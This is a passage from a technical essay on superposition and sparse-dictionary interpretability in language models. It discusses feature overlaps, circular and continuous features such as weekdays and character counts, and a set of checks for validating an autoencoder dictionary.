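In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured overlaps between rows of the output heads of models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families. The output head is a language model's last matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the final activation vector. With the rows scaled to unit length, the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d as the model width d increased, as it would for random directions. The data were noisy, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

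They did fit an exponent, 0.91 ± 0.04, for how the width-dependent part of a model's prediction error falls as the width d grows. They argue that overlaps cause this error, which would make the exponent 1. The fit is consistent with that explanation, but it does not measure overlaps, and wider models in these families also tend to have more layers.

If the mean squared overlap keeps falling as 1/d, the rows cannot all share a strong common direction, because a shared direction would stop the fall. But the mean can be low even when some pairs overlap heavily. With 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, giving every token one partner with an overlap of 0.9 would raise the mean by only 7% while making δ_2 at least 0.9. The mean also doesn't show whether overlaps differ between common and rare features. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, overlaps among the most frequent features were close to the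 theoretical minimum, while those among rarer features were larger.

The output head is also the wrong place to test the assumptions behind most interpretability arguments. Its rows are probes rather than representation vectors, and they detect tokens rather than more abstract features. They also act on the last layer, so they provide no direct evidence about the middle layers, where researchers train most of the dictionaries discussed so far.

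For middle layers, there is better evidence about activation vectors than about feature directions. Delisle and Tan's dominant directions, described earlier, show how unevenly activations can vary. Vompa cites a 2019 study by Ethayarajh as evidence that language-model activations are not spread uniformly overall, and a 2021 study by Cai and others as evidence that they are more uniform within the subspace of a single concept.

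Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured an offset that changes with context. They took excerpts of web text that ended in a day of the week, recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last word, and projected it onto a plane in which the seven days form a ring. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, not much less than the distance between neighbouring days (0.90 times the radius).

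They then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, so most of it had been a shift that the preceding text caused equally in all seven days. This shift interferes with a probe for "Tuesday" and can be large enough to make one day look like another. Comparing versions of the same text that differ in one word removes the shift.

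### Which features occur together?

The clearest measurements of co-activation come from features that researchers can define in advance. In Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia data, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". In their autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, no two of the twelve months had orthogonal directions. A linear decoder still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, because the overlaps between their directions followed the correlations between the months.

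This kind of dependence also occurs inside a language model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. It reports ten features that track the number of characters since the last line break, each active over its own range of counts. The ranges overlap, so two neighbouring features are active together for most counts, while features for distant counts are not.

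The directions of the co-active features probably also overlap. Most of the information about the count lies in a six-dimensional subspace. If the ten directions lay entirely in that subspace, their root-mean-square overlap would be at least 0.27, about 17 times the typical overlap in the running case.

This is a problem for the typical-case theorems, which assume either that features are active independently or that their directions are random and unrelated to which features are active. Training can violate the second assumption by arranging directions according to which features occur together. This happened in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues when dimensions were scarce.

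### Does each feature have one direction?

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) showed that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to solve problems such as finding the day two days after Monday.

Linear probes can still read features arranged in a circle, but with a smaller margin. Suppose a model stores each day of the week at an angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ). A probe pointing towards Tuesday reads 1 for Tuesday and cos(360°/7), or 0.62, for Monday and Wednesday. A threshold halfway between these values tolerates an error of 0.19 instead of 0.5. If every reading in the running case had a margin this small, the typical-case formula would allow only four active features instead of 30.

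Separate one-dimensional features can also form a circle. In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, the directions for the month words formed one, although each input recorded only whether each word was present. The correlations between months were cyclic, and the network learned directions with the same pattern. A circular plot is therefore weak evidence that a model has a single circular feature.

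Other networks form such shapes even when their inputs are uncorrelated, because they compute with a continuous value. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, with each pair of cities appearing only once. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate subspace left the network 93% accurate, while removing it cut accuracy to 22%.

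One way to tell the two cases apart is to test whether points between the known values represent anything in the model. Gupta and colleagues did this for the days of the week. When they moved a layer 2 activation around the ring at constant speed, Llama's later activations and predictions changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. The change was smoother when they intervened close to the output, which may explain why earlier work found a continuous ring.

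The spaces between the days did not represent the time of day either. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction associated with "early" and "late" changed the prediction by one to two hours.

The spaces between days on the ring also didn't represent uncertainty between two days. When a text said that a flight left "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved closer to the ring's centre. The days therefore behave more like seven separate directions that share a plane. But these directions don't simply add, because the sum of a half-active Monday and a half-active Tuesday would lie between the two days.

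Gupta and colleagues tested only one concept, days of the week, which is itself discrete. They also caution that low sensitivity to small changes, which they used to identify the seven states, may not be a reliable sign that a model normally uses a region of activation space.

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better case of a continuous feature. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve rather than lying along a single direction, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe can still predict the count after the first layer, with an R² of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced an activation's component in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count, the model changed whether it broke the line.

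The probe's success therefore shows that the count can be read out linearly, but not that the model writes it along one direction. Adding a multiple of the probe direction would generally move the activation off the curve, to a point that may not correspond to any count. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between a single line, which would place 150 counts too close together to distinguish reliably, and 150 orthogonal directions, which would take up too many dimensions.

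Whether the assumptions hold depends partly on which description of the curve the researcher chooses. If its six coordinates are treated as six features, the one-direction assumption holds, because the activation vector is a linear function of them. But these features are neither independent nor sparse, since all six depend on the same count and are active on nearly every token. The ten features from the dictionary are sparser, but neighbouring ones still occur together.

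The opposite problem is a direction whose meaning changes with the text. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found dense pairs that seemed to track the current topic. In one text a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from press conferences. Pushing activations along these directions changed what the model wrote.

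A language model then judged which member of the pair each continuation matched. For the pairs with the strongest effects, it judged 2 to 5% of cases unclear when its examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. The directions might still have one general meaning that nobody has recognised. If they don't, a label based on one set of texts will be wrong for others, however accurately a probe measures the value.

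### Measuring sparsity with a sparse dictionary

Much of the evidence for sparsity in middle layers is circular because it comes from dictionaries trained to be sparse. The training target largely determines how many latents are active. The sparsity penalty also affects the latents' directions. In the earlier example of absorption, it turned two orthogonal features into latents with a cosine of 0.707. Overlaps between latents can therefore reflect the penalty as well as the model's geometry.

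An autoencoder's latent frequencies can make a model's activations look sparser than they are. McDougall and colleagues removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens by using a strong enough penalty on frequent latents. But the retraining experiment on Gemma 2 suggests that dense signals are part of the activations, so the penalty may only have spread them over several latents or moved them into the reconstruction error.

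Good scores on the usual measures do not solve the problem because, as Shi and colleagues also stress, autoencoders kept near random directions score almost as well. Evidence is stronger when it does not depend on a dictionary, as with the output head, the swapped weekdays and the known character counts. Sun and colleagues used a dictionary, but they also changed the activations and checked whether the result changed.

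A useful control would be to train the same autoencoder on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The samples have no sparse features, so only a difference between the results on real and Gaussian data would be evidence of sparsity.

### Checking one dictionary

Nobody knows a language model's true matrix A, and certifying RIP would be infeasible even if we did. A researcher can still test one dictionary at one layer on a stated collection of text. Passing the tests would show how well a linear readout recovers the latents, but not that the latents are the model's own features. Let a_i be the decoder directions and b_i the encoder directions, scaled so that ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ = 1.

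The first check is to compute every overlap C_ij = ⟨b_i, a_j⟩, about a billion numbers for the Qwen autoencoder. For each latent, the researcher adds up the k largest positive overlaps and, separately, the k most negative ones, because latents cannot be negative. Both sums must stay within the tolerated error. The second check is to look for decoder directions that are nearly parallel or opposite, because a single pair with a cosine above 0.707 in absolute value puts the dictionary outside the RIP theorems.

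The second check measures interference on held-out text. If r is the part of the activation vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, then

⟨b_i, x⟩ = z_i + Σ_{j≠i} z_j C_ij + ⟨b_i, r⟩.

Following Vompa, the researcher should record errors on active and inactive latents separately, because a threshold has to separate the two groups.

The values z_i must come from a source other than the encoder under test, because that encoder marks a latent as active exactly when its reading is high. A sparse solver using the decoder directions can supply them. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the values, build an activation vector from them and add the residual from a real input. When estimating the failure rate, the researcher should not treat tokens from the same text as independent.

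For the third check, the researcher draws new sets of active latents, including each latent independently at its original frequency, and recomputes the interference. If the real interference is much larger than in these sets, overlapping latents tend to occur together and their errors add up. The researcher can then find which latents are responsible by comparing each overlapping pair's co-occurrence rate to the product of the two latents' frequencies.

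The last check uses unusual inputs, such as texts that combine overlapping latents which seldom occur together, as in "Christmas in July", and texts in other languages and formats. Replacing only one word of a text, as Gupta and colleagues did, separates the effect of a feature from that of its context. If users might try to evade a monitor, the researcher should also search for inputs that make it fail.

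| Check | A good result supports | A bad result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of the k largest overlaps | A uniform guarantee for k active latents with values up to 1, if the residual is negligible | A uniform guarantee with these probes |
| Interference on held-out text | A typical-case guarantee for similar text | That guarantee at the stated failure rate |
| Comparison with independent latents | Formulas that assume independence, as approximations | Relying on those formulas |
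| Unusual inputs | A typical-case guarantee for the kinds of input tested | Any uniform guarantee that covers the failed input |
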